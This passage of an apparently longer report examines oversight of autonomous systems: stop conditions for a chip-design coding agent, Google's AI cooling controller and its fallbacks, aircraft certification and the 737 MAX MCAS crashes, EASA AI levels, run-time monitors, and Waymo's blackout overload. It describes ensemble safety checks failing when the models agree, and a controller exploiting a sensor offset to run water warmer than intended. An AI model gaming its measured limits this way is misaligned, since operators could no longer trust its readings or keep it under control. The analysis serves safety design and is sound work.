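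An agent preparing a design for tape-out should stop and ask an engineer if it finds any of three gaps, no matter how high its coverage is. Sign-off practice enforces some of these stops better than others.

Every point excluded from coverage needs a reason that someone other than the agent can check. Teams commonly review exclusions before sign-off, but a block can meet its coverage target without that review, because the software leaves excluded points out of the calculation. Mohan gives the typical target as at least 98% for each kind of code coverage. In a block with 19,147 points, that target could also leave about 380 untested with no explanation.

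Formal tools classify properties as proved, disproved or undecided. A disproved property normally stops a release, while the company's rules determine whether an undecided one does. The agent should treat both an undecided result and a bounded pass as unproved. Tools often run out of time on large designs, so requiring a proof of every property would be unrealistic. When a proof is missing, an engineer should decide whether simulation is an acceptable substitute and record the reason.

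**A specification clause with no test** is the hardest gap to detect automatically. Code coverage measures how much of the design the tests exercise, and functional coverage measures how much of a list of behaviors they exercise, so both can reach 100% without testing a clause that nobody put on the list. Many teams keep a plan that links requirements to tests. Safety standards for cars and aircraft require such links and are stricter where a failure would be more severe, but elsewhere the decision is largely up to the team.

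An agent can number the clauses, find the test or property for each one and stop if any clause has none. A test linked to a clause may not check it properly, so an engineer can also break the design on purpose. If a version of the buffer that ignores reset still passes the reset test, that test isn't checking the reset clause.

The agent should repeat these checks after its last edit, because a result from an earlier version may no longer apply. Wang would keep an old result only if nothing it depends on has changed. This rule is inconvenient for an agent that keeps correcting its own RTL, because a one-line fix can invalidate many proofs and timing results.

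An agent could make many changes without approval to a design running on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. An FPGA runs far more test cases than a simulator in the same time, and restoring an earlier design only requires reloading a file. The final chip has different physical timing, though, so passing tests on an FPGA is not enough to let the agent approve the tape-out.

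## Google's data-centre cooling, where uncertainty limits the controller

A cooling controller can replace a bad setting within minutes, whereas a finished chip can't be corrected. Since 2018, Google has let an AI system choose settings for cooling some of its data centres. Too little cooling slows down or damages servers, and too much wastes electricity.

### From recommendations to direct control

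A data centre's cooling plant includes pumps, chillers (large refrigeration machines) and cooling towers, which release heat into the outside air. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes how DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors in the plant. One group of networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could avoid settings that would break operating limits.

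When Google turned on the recommendations at a live data centre, cooling energy fell by 40% and PUE overhead, the part of PUE above 1, fell by 15%. At a site with a PUE of 1.10, for example, a 15% cut in overhead would lower PUE to 1.085 and save about 1.4% of the site's total energy.

Operators checked each recommendation and carried it out themselves. They learned some better practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load across more equipment. But *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators found the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Although they would have to deal with any failure, they were the ones who asked whether a more autonomous system could achieve similar savings without the manual work.

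The direct controller makes a decision every five minutes, or 288 a day. If each human review cost $50, reviewing every decision would cost $14,400 a day and would make sense only if errors were frequent or very expensive.

### One control cycle

Each five-minute cycle has six steps:

1. Software in the cloud reads the latest measurements from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict the energy use and temperatures that would follow from different combinations of settings.
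3. The software discards combinations whose predictions are too uncertain.
4. It checks the rest against limits set by the operators and picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
5. The data centre's local control system checks the chosen settings against its own limits.
6. If they pass, the local system applies them.

The second check protects the plant if the cloud software has a fault or an out-of-date list of limits. It can't catch a setting that is within both sets of limits but still bad for the plant.

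The fallback is conventional control. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state, gradually, to avoid sudden changes. Operators can also end AI control at any time, and the site's ordinary rules then take over. A coding agent can stop and wait for an answer, but servers keep producing heat, so something else must run the cooling plant while people investigate.

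### Uncertainty as disagreement between models

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) explains in detail the uncertainty calculation for a similar controller. This controller uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns from the results of its actions which ones work best. DeepMind and Google tested it in commercial buildings with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems.

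The controller uses an ensemble of ten neural networks with the same design. Each starts with different random weights and receives the training data in a different order. If the networks have seen plenty of similar cases, their predictions should be close together. On unfamiliar cases, they tend to disagree. The controller measures this disagreement by the standard deviation of the ten predictions, and keeps a setting only if

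average prediction + standard deviation ≤ limit

Suppose the cooling water must stay at or below 45°F. If the networks predict 44.2°F on average with a standard deviation of 0.5°F, the sum is 44.7°F and the setting passes. With the same average but a standard deviation of 1.2°F, the sum is 45.4°F and the controller discards the setting.

Uncertainty therefore first reduces the controller's choices. If no permitted setting remains, the controller hands the plant back to the conventional rules.

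A margin of one standard deviation is fairly small. Even if the prediction errors followed a bell curve and the ensemble's spread were calibrated, a setting that only just passed would break the limit about 16% of the time. That may be acceptable when the result is slightly warm water, and the building managers did allow small violations, but it would be far too risky for a limit that prevents an explosion.

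### When the models agree and are wrong

Agreement among the networks is weak evidence that a prediction is right when they have all learned from the same data. The buildings' conventional controllers often used the same settings for long periods, so their records held little information about the effects of other settings. Luo and colleagues found that models trained on these records often gave the same prediction whatever settings the researchers entered. The models still scored well on ordinary accuracy tests because weather and demand explain most of the results when settings barely change.

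Suppose all ten networks learn to predict about 44.2°F for every setting, with a standard deviation of 0.1°F. A setting that would really heat the water to 48°F then passes easily, because the prediction plus one standard deviation is only 44.3°F. Luo and colleagues did not report how much the networks disagreed when they had this fault, so this example is inferred from how the models learned. It is the same problem as when programs from different coding agents shared the circle mistake, and these ten networks have even more in common than those programs did.

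To look for the fault, the researchers tested the models against engineering knowledge. For example, running two chillers uses more energy than running one at low demand, but less at high demand. They changed the number of chillers in a model's input and checked whether the predicted energy use changed as expected. A score combining a few dozen such tests became the main criterion for deploying a new model. Removing less useful inputs improved the scores but sometimes reduced ordinary prediction accuracy. They also trained only on data from periods when the AI was in control, although they had about ten times as much from the conventional controller.

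A faulty sensor could also cause errors across the whole ensemble. At one site, the thermometers inside the chillers read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe. The AI learned to set the chillers to 47°F so that the main thermometer read 45°F, the highest value allowed. This saved energy, but if the main thermometer was the inaccurate one, the water was too warm. Neither the ten networks nor a safety check that used the same thermometer would have detected the error. Comparing the main thermometer with a second, recently calibrated one would be a better safeguard than adding more networks.

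### Familiar settings and better ones

A controller that stays near familiar settings makes more reliable predictions but learns little about whether other settings would be better. Luo and colleagues' controller chose the setting with the best predicted energy use 95% of the time, after applying a penalty for disagreement among its networks. The other 5% of the time, it picked at random from promising settings and applied a bonus for disagreement, because trying uncertain settings would provide more information. Both kinds of choice had to stay within the same limits. The controller ran about 14 experiments on a full day of AI control, and the researchers retrained the networks daily on the results.

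A small amount of deliberate experimentation can be more useful than a long record of normal operation. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues varied fan speeds and water valves at random on a data centre's server floor for three hours, keeping each change small and within a safe range. A controller based on those three hours cost 3% to 11% less to run, under comparable conditions, than one based on a week of ordinary records. Each controller ran for only about a day, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

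Google restricted its 2018 controller to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen the range later. Operators should widen such a range in small steps, because data from inside the old range doesn't reliably predict what happens far outside it.

### How much energy the systems saved

| System | Basis of comparison | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Google's recommendations (Evans and Gao) | Recommendations on and off at a live data centre | 40% of cooling energy |
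| Google's direct control (Gamble and Gao) | Efficiency before AI control | 12% at launch, about 30% after nine months |
| Server-floor controller (Lazic and colleagues) | About a day of AI control and a week of existing control | About 9% of floor cooling costs |
| University campus (Luo and colleagues) | Alternating days for three months | 9% of cooling-plant energy |
| Mixed-use commercial building (Luo and colleagues) | Alternating days for three months | 13% of cooling-plant energy |

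The 30% figure comes from a comparison with past performance, so changes in the weather, servers or equipment could account for some of it. The figures for the two commercial sites are more reliable. The AI and the conventional controller took turns running each plant, a day at a time, and the researchers left out the first two hours after each handover. They then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and demand. They had also tuned the conventional controller beforehand, which made it harder to beat.

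The AI broke the temperature and other operating limits about as often as the conventional controller did. Some limits were too strict for either to meet, and the researchers relaxed them. Savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment had less spare capacity. The trials took place between seasons, so they give less evidence about the hottest weeks, when a cooling failure would do the most harm.

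*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts this work as two field experiments, not a broad, lasting deployment. It also doesn't count Google's own data-centre controller as confirmed reinforcement learning, because the public evidence doesn't rule out a simpler predictive method. Which method Google used has little effect on how much autonomy is safe, since either can make confident mistakes in conditions its data doesn't cover.

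### Autonomous control of industrial plant in 2026

Autonomous control is now a commercial product for process plants, such as those that make chemicals and fuels. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced that CENTUM, the company's plant control system, would support "AI control" from November 19, 2026. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) reports that the function uses reinforcement learning and runs inside the controller at the plant, and that operators monitor it much like an ordinary control loop.

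In an earlier trial of the technique in 2022, the AI operated two valves on a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days. The plant formally adopted it in 2023. The AI used 40% less steam than manual operation to hold the liquid level, but this doesn't show how much steam it would save compared with a well-tuned automatic controller.

Honeywell's Experion Cognition is more ambitious than Google's controller, which hands over to conventional rules when something goes wrong. Honeywell wants its AI agents to act at such moments. *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (Hydrocarbon Processing, June 2026) describes a live demonstration at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi, where the agents recommend actions and make some decisions automatically to prevent or resolve abnormal situations. The announcement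 gives no error rate or measured saving. Abnormal situations are rare and varied, so there is probably little past data on the ones the agents are meant to handle.

*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 deployment that used reinforcement learning from recorded data to cut energy use by 14% to 21%. In July 2026, NTT Data and Daikin planned to start a trial of a system that predicts server temperatures and adjusts the cooling, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*. But *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, finds that evidence from real deployments has lagged behind the development of algorithms.

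*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid-cooled supercomputers, proposes a cautious route from simulation to real use. Engineers would first test the controller on a small physical rig. They would then run it in "shadow mode", where it receives live data and records its decisions but changes nothing. Finally, they would let it control a non-critical part of the plant under supervision. Engineers can safely find strange decisions and software faults in shadow mode, but they can't see how the plant would have responded to the AI's settings. A model that has learned nothing about the effects of its actions could therefore still look good.

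### What made autonomy acceptable

Cooling usually changes slowly enough for someone to correct a mistake. Luo and colleagues' controller predicted 15 minutes ahead and could change most settings every five minutes. Some chemical reactions can run out of control faster than that, and a batch of medicine may be ruined even if the temperature soon returns to normal.

A leak in a liquid-cooled AI server may require staff to stop computing jobs, cut power and close valves quickly. NVIDIA (2026), which makes such servers, offers software that takes these steps automatically under preset policies based on the leak's location and how many devices it affects. This is close to Ghanem's pre-authorised envelope, because people choose the response before the emergency. A fixed rule suits this job better than a learned prediction, since few operators have had enough leaks to learn from.

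Hard limits also need to cover the actual danger. Luo and colleagues could guarantee that the AI obeyed its 59 limits on settings, but could only predict whether it would meet the 24 limits on results, such as water temperature. The limits took considerable work to write, and some combinations of them left no permitted action. In many process plants, the important quantity is hard to measure directly. The new version of CENTUM can estimate a product's concentration from temperatures, pressures and flows, but a limit on that estimate is only as reliable as the model that produces it.

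With a working fallback, operators can take control back from the AI with little disruption. At Google and in the commercial buildings, the conventional rules had already run the plant, and the trials regularly tested the handover by alternating days between the AI and those rules. A new plant, or one in the middle of a difficult start-up, may have no automatic controller that can take over. The distillation column's AI was compared with manual operation, which suggests that the fallback was a person. That works only if someone is available and still knows how to run the column. Honeywell promotes its system partly as a way for less experienced operators to run plants, which could leave fewer people able to take over when the AI fails.

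Any loss would also fall mainly on Google, which set the limits. It pays for the electricity and any damaged servers, although an outage would affect users of Gmail and Search too. The commercial building in the trials with Trane contained flats and a clinic, so some of the harm from a cooling failure would have fallen on residents and patients who had not chosen the controller.

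## Aircraft certification, where evidence rises with the severity of failure

Pilots may have only seconds to correct a fault soon after take-off, while operators usually have minutes to correct a bad cooling setting. Aviation regulators therefore start from the worst effect a system's failure could have when they decide how much evidence the system needs before it enters service.

### Severity classes and assurance levels

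Engineers list the ways a system could fail and classify each failure by its worst effect on the aircraft and the people in it. For large aeroplanes, the class sets a maximum probability for the failure and a development assurance level, which determines how rigorously the developers must build and check the system.

| Class | Worst effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
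|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Reduced control or backup, or a significant increase in the crew's work | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or serious injury or death for a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

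The US rule, which the website CustomsMobile reproduces, also prohibits any single fault from causing a catastrophic failure. A very reliable part is therefore not enough if nothing would compensate for its failure.

These probabilities apply to hardware, which wears out and breaks at random. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explains in its 2024 guidance on machine learning that engineers don't normally calculate a failure rate for software. Testing couldn't show that the rate was low enough for the catastrophic class, because by the rule of three that would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying non-stop. Engineers use the assurance level instead, on the theory that a more thorough process leaves fewer mistakes.

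DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A. At level D, developers mainly have to show that the software meets its high-level requirements. At level A, they must also trace each requirement through the detailed design to the source code and back, review the code, and account for any machine instructions the compiler added. Someone other than the author must check 30 of the level A objectives, compared with two at level D. Independent checking lowers the chance that one person's misunderstanding affects both the work and the check.

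Level A also requires stricter test coverage than the line and branch counts common in chip design. Suppose a warning should sound if the flaps are up and either the speed is low or the nose is high. Level C requires tests that run every line of the code, and one test that sounds the warning does this. Level B also requires a test in which the warning stays silent. Level A requires tests showing that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself, which takes at least four tests. If a programmer forgot the "nose is high" condition, the tests for levels B and C could all pass, but the level A tests would expose the mistake.

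The scheme depends on giving each failure the right severity class. If engineers rate a failure too low, they can follow every later step correctly and still build an unsafe aircraft.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and these tended to push the plane's nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), conventional software that moved the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down. It activated only in manual flight with the flaps up. If the pilots corrected the tail's movement but the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS activated again after five seconds.

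The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from either could activate MCAS. Indonesia's accident investigators listed this reliance on a single sensor as one of nine factors that contributed to the first crash, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*.

Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major". *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, explains that this rating assumed pilots would easily recognise the movement and respond in time. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* gives the assumed response time as three seconds, following guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

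During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far, raising the limit from 0.6 degrees (Anchorage Daily News, *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design*, 2019) to 2.5 degrees (Bellamy, 2019). After Boeing revised the system in 2016, pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator and the rating stayed at "major". Bellamy reports that this rating ruled out further analysis of how the failure could happen.

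The simulator tests also made the pilots' job easier than it would be in the air. Boeing simulated the tail movement that MCAS would command, but not the false sensor reading that could cause it. In flight, that false reading would also set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall.

On October 29, 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each movement, but only partly at the end, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

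On March 10, 2019, the sensor readings on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 differed by 59 degrees. The crew appear to have followed part of the correct procedure by using the switches that disconnect the tail's electric motor, but the aircraft was still out of balance and they had to keep pulling back on the controls. The motor appears from the data to have been reconnected about half a minute before the crash. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

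The classification had relied on the pilots to an extent that nobody had tested. Suppose false activations happened once in 100,000 flight hours, the most the "major" class allows, and each would cause a crash unless the pilots stopped it. The pilots would then have to stop 9,999 of every 10,000 to meet the limit for catastrophic failures, which is one in a billion flight hours. The NTSB describes three flights with the fault, and only one landed safely. Its crew, who flew the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before its crash, used the disconnect switches. Three flights are too few to estimate how often pilots would stop the fault, but they make 99.99% very hard to believe.

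The lesson for AI is narrow, because MCAS was not a learned system and nothing suggests that its code malfunctioned. If a safety case counts a person as a safeguard, someone must show that this person can recognise the failure and act in time, amid all the other alarms the failure would cause. Being able to override the system is not enough, since the pilots could stop or reverse MCAS at any moment. The NTSB noted that FAA guidance allowed assumptions about pilots' responses without clear direction on how to account for multiple alerts, and it called for better ways of testing those assumptions.

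The redesigned MCAS relied less on the pilots. Shepardson (2019) reports that it would not operate if the two sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and that it could operate only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. Either change would have greatly reduced what the crews had to deal with.

### EASA's AI levels

EASA's 2024 guidance classifies AI systems by how much authority the person keeps.

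| Level | What the AI does | The person's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Adding a prediction to a display |
| 1B | Supports a choice between options | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency |
| 2A | Acts automatically, while the person can check and override every decision | Full | An automatic landing that the pilot can abandon |
| 2B | Makes some decisions and shares tasks with the person | Partial | A virtual co-pilot |
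| 3A | Decides and acts, while the person can step in after an alert | Limited | Drones that one operator supervises as a fleet |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None | None given |

The AI level is separate from the assurance level, so a system that only displays information can still need strong evidence if a wrong display could cause a crash. This avoids the weakness of scales that leave out the consequences of an error.

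The "full" authority at level 2A calls for some caution. A learned version of MCAS would probably have been at that level, because it would have acted automatically and the pilots could have overridden it. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough and asks whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions.

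### What the European proposals require and exclude

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. They cover AI levels 1 and 2 and apply to models that learn from labelled or unlabelled data, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the specifications to the existing rules for each part of aviation.

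In *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the aviation training publisher Halldale, EASA says the proposal requires organisations to measure performance in service, detect deviations and keep records that investigators can use. The proposal also initially limits how critical an AI system can be, and prohibits safety-related AI from learning during operation. Developers can retrain a model offline, but must then introduce the new version through a controlled change process.

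Under its 2024 guidance, EASA would initially reject any machine-learning component that needs assurance level A or B, which excludes functions whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. For models that learn from unlabelled data, it would accept only level D. EASA cites limited operating experience and a lack of accepted methods for meeting the hardest objectives.

In June, however, EASA (2026) released a draft third version of the guidance that adds level 3 systems and reinforcement learning. But in the Halldale article, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, says EASA doesn't expect to approve level 2 or 3A systems before 2035, or level 3B systems before 2050.

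The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, reasonably wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system. It also wants regulators to allow only AI that supports human decisions. It told Halldale that systems whose reasoning nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical work, and that humans should remain the sole decision-makers. But the MCAS crashes show that leaving the final decision to a pilot gives little protection if the pilot can't understand the situation quickly enough.

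EASA also has a rule of thumb for AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need approval. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the tool needs evidence in proportion to the risk. An engineering firm outside aviation could sensibly apply the same test to a coding agent.

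### The operational design domain

Evidence about a system is valid only for the conditions in which the system was assessed. EASA calls these conditions the operational design domain for the machine-learning component and the operational domain for the whole system.

The domain must define allowed combinations of conditions as well as the limits on each condition. Suppose developers assess a landing camera in daylight with at least 3 kilometres of visibility, and at dusk with at least 8. A dusk landing with 5 kilometres of visibility is outside the domain, although each condition is acceptable in other combinations.

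Applicants must show that their evidence leaves no gaps inside the domain. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) describes one approach that EASA suggests, which is to divide the domain into small boxes and check the data in each. Dividing two conditions into ten ranges each gives 100 boxes. Doing the same with ten conditions gives 10 billion, most of which will probably contain no data. A good average can hide poor results in one part of the domain, so EASA asks developers to look for regions with unusually high error.

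The system must also detect when it leaves the domain. Under the 2024 guidance, it has to monitor three things:

- whether its inputs are within the assessed range and distribution;
- whether its outputs are within their performance limits;
- whether its confidence is high enough.

A speed or temperature is easy to check against a limit, but a camera image is much harder to check because there is no simple list of limits for what a runway may look like. EASA suggests a separate detector for unfamiliar images, but such a detector will also miss some of them.

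Once the system detects that it has left the domain, something else has to keep the aircraft safe. A conventional function can take over, or an alert can prompt the crew to follow a procedure. If the design relies on an alert, the developers have to show that the crew can respond in time.

### The FAA's approach

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) relies more on the existing certification system. It recommends starting with low-risk uses and applying the experience gained there to riskier ones. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which changes in service and needs a different kind of assurance. It also advises treating AI as a tool, so that responsibility stays with the people and companies that design and operate it.

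The roadmap has no equivalent of EASA's six levels and no fixed exclusion of assurance levels A and B. This could help the FAA approve a system with unusually strong evidence, but it gives developers less warning of what the regulator will reject. A joint European and American technical standard for machine learning may narrow the difference, but *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) notes that it was still a draft in October 2026, with publication due on December 31.

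### Can anyone verify a learned system?

An important objection to putting learned systems in aircraft is that nobody can check them line by line. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that DO-178C calls for each requirement to be traceable to the code that implements it. In a neural network, training sets many weights, and no particular weight corresponds to a requirement such as "turn away from the other aircraft". Code coverage also helps little, because a single input can run almost every line of a network's code.

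The same paper argues that neural networks also break the assumption that identical inputs give identical outputs. This objection is weaker, because a network with fixed weights can normally give the same answer each time. The main difficulty is predicting its answer to an input nobody has tried.

Mathematical proof can partly solve this. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes how an early tool, Reluplex, proved ten safety properties of small collision-avoidance networks. But computing time grew exponentially with network size, and a later comparison found no tool that was both complete and practical for large networks.

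One reply is to restrict learned systems to uses that require less evidence. Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that some machine-learning systems, such as one that reads runway signs, can meet conventional standards up to level C. This finding supports EASA's limit but doesn't cover the systems where a mistake would do the most harm.

Another approach is to add a **run-time monitor with a simpler backup**. The monitor checks the learned component's output in flight and switches to a conventional system if the output looks unsafe. Developers can verify the monitor and the backup line by line, so the safety case depends less on understanding the network. The redesigned MCAS uses a basic version of this idea, comparing two sensors and switching the function off if they disagree.

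The monitor has to be extremely good if the possible failure is catastrophic. Suppose a learned component gives a dangerous output once in 10,000 flight hours. Harm follows if the monitor misses it, with probability m, or if the monitor catches it and the backup fails, with probability b. For small values, the chance of harm per flight hour is about

0.0001 × (m + b)

To meet the limit for a major failure, m + b must be no more than 10%, which is realistic for many monitors. The catastrophic limit requires no more than one in 100,000. The calculation also depends on the monitor's misses being independent of the network's errors, but fog, for example, could cause both. EASA therefore asks developers to check that components they treat as independent have uncorrelated errors.

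In a conventional aircraft system, designers can sometimes give a component a lower assurance level if another, independent component protects against its failure. EASA doesn't yet accept such reductions for items within a machine-learning component. A backup can make the aircraft safer, but it probably won't get a level A or B network approved.

Christensen and colleagues study a stronger arrangement, called a Safety Net, for software that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The software uses a table that lists the correct instruction for each situation. Even a heavily reduced version of the table takes more than 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can imitate the table in much less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

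The developers compare the network with the table at every point and save every disagreement in a small second table. In flight, the system checks this second table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. In the best designs, the network was right at least 97% of the time, and the second table corrected the rest. The complete system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres, and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones.

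This gives the correct instruction at every point in the table, however poor the network is, because a worse network only needs a larger second table. But real speeds and positions fall between those points, so developers also have to justify the answers there. The tests used simplified tables, up to 10,000 times smaller than the full ones. The method also needs a complete list of correct answers, which nobody has for a camera system that recognises runways. That system would still depend on a monitor and a backup.

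## Waymo's robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

When an aircraft's automatic system fails, a simpler system or the crew can take over. A robotaxi has no driver, so in uncertain situations it may need help from a person far away. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, built its cars to request this help. This worked well until a power cut on December 20, 2025 caused many of them to send requests at once.

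### Who takes over and who answers for a crash

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. Levels 2 to 4 differ mainly in who must deal with a situation the system can't handle.

| Level | Who must take over | Who usually answers for a crash |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, who watches the road all the time and must be ready to act at any moment | The driver |
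| 3 | A person in the car, who may look away but must respond when the system asks | Depends on the law and on whether the system had asked in good time |
| 4 | Nobody; the system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself | The company behind the system |

A **minimal risk condition** is a self-driving car's fallback state when it can't continue a trip. It is a stable stop, for example on the hard shoulder, that lowers the risk of a crash. Waymo runs its driverless service as level 4.

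California's current rules illustrate the last column. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which autonomous vehicles may use public roads. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that police can send the manufacturer a notice when an autonomous vehicle commits a moving violation. With a level 2 car, the ticket goes to the driver. The notice covers only the traffic offence, so an injured person would still have to claim compensation under ordinary injury or product liability law.

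### What happened on December 20

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. The remote staff give advice, which the car can accept or reject, but they don't drive the car.

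Most of the times below come from a filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides. The start time of the main outage comes from Smart Cities Dive, and the mayor's message comes from Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals go dark |
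| 1:09 pm | The main outage begins; it peaks two hours later at about 130,000 customers |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire truck |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends the service |

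Waymo doesn't explain why the surge came hours after the lights failed. The sun set shortly before 5 pm, so darkness may have made the intersections harder to judge.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of them were in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they couldn't proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as congestion. Even if all had been at dark signals, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four signals crossed.

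A few of the stops did serious harm. According to a summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, of a city hearing in March 2026, people had to retrieve cars at least 63 times, and at least three cars hindered emergency services. The cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure seems to be the number of stops rather than cars. San Francisco told the state regulator that its records can't fully show how the stops affected emergency response, so more than three cars may have hindered emergency services.

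City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also slowed the hotline, so the overload delayed the people trying to get cars moved.

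Fortune quotes Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software fault in the cars. Waymo's timeline partly supports this, since almost an hour passed between the surge and the suspension. But stopping in the road to wait for an answer was also a design choice in the cars' software.

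### When every car asks at once

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If they all worked without a break, they could give each car an average of 1.4 minutes of help an hour. That may be plenty when cars need help for unrelated reasons, because few will ask in the same minute, but a blackout gives them all the same reason to ask at once.

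Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team can answer 600 one-minute requests an hour and normally gets 300, so most cars receive an answer almost immediately. If a blackout raises the number to 3,000 an hour, the queue grows by 2,400 an hour, or 40 a minute. After 15 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will take an hour to reach the front.

A real queue would grow more slowly, because a car that is already waiting doesn't ask again. Suppose the 3,000 requests come from 800 cars, each of which asks once for every 16 minutes it spends driving. After t hours, the number of cars waiting is about

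640 × (1 − e^(−3.75t))

About 170 cars are standing still, waiting for an answer, after five minutes, and 540 after half an hour. The number levels off at 640, four fifths of the fleet, because the other 160 cars make 600 requests an hour, which is all the team can answer. By then, each car waits about an hour for an answer.

For one car on an ordinary day, requesting a review is sensible because it takes a minute of somebody's time, and a wrong crossing could kill someone. The threshold formula treats the burden of a review as fixed, but during a blackout it rises with every car that requests one. Each request lengthens the wait for the cars behind it in the queue, and each waiting car may block a street. No single car can observe that burden, so the company has to set the threshold for the whole fleet and change it when conditions change.

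Staffing for the worst hour would take five times as many people, most of them idle on a normal day. Cutting requests by 80% would reduce the load to exactly 600 an hour, which still leaves no slack when several arrive together.

Answering requests in a better order would also help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays even longer than the staff shortage alone would. Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. The cars at the back of such a line can't move until the front one does, so answering the front car first might free several.

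### Stopping in a live lane

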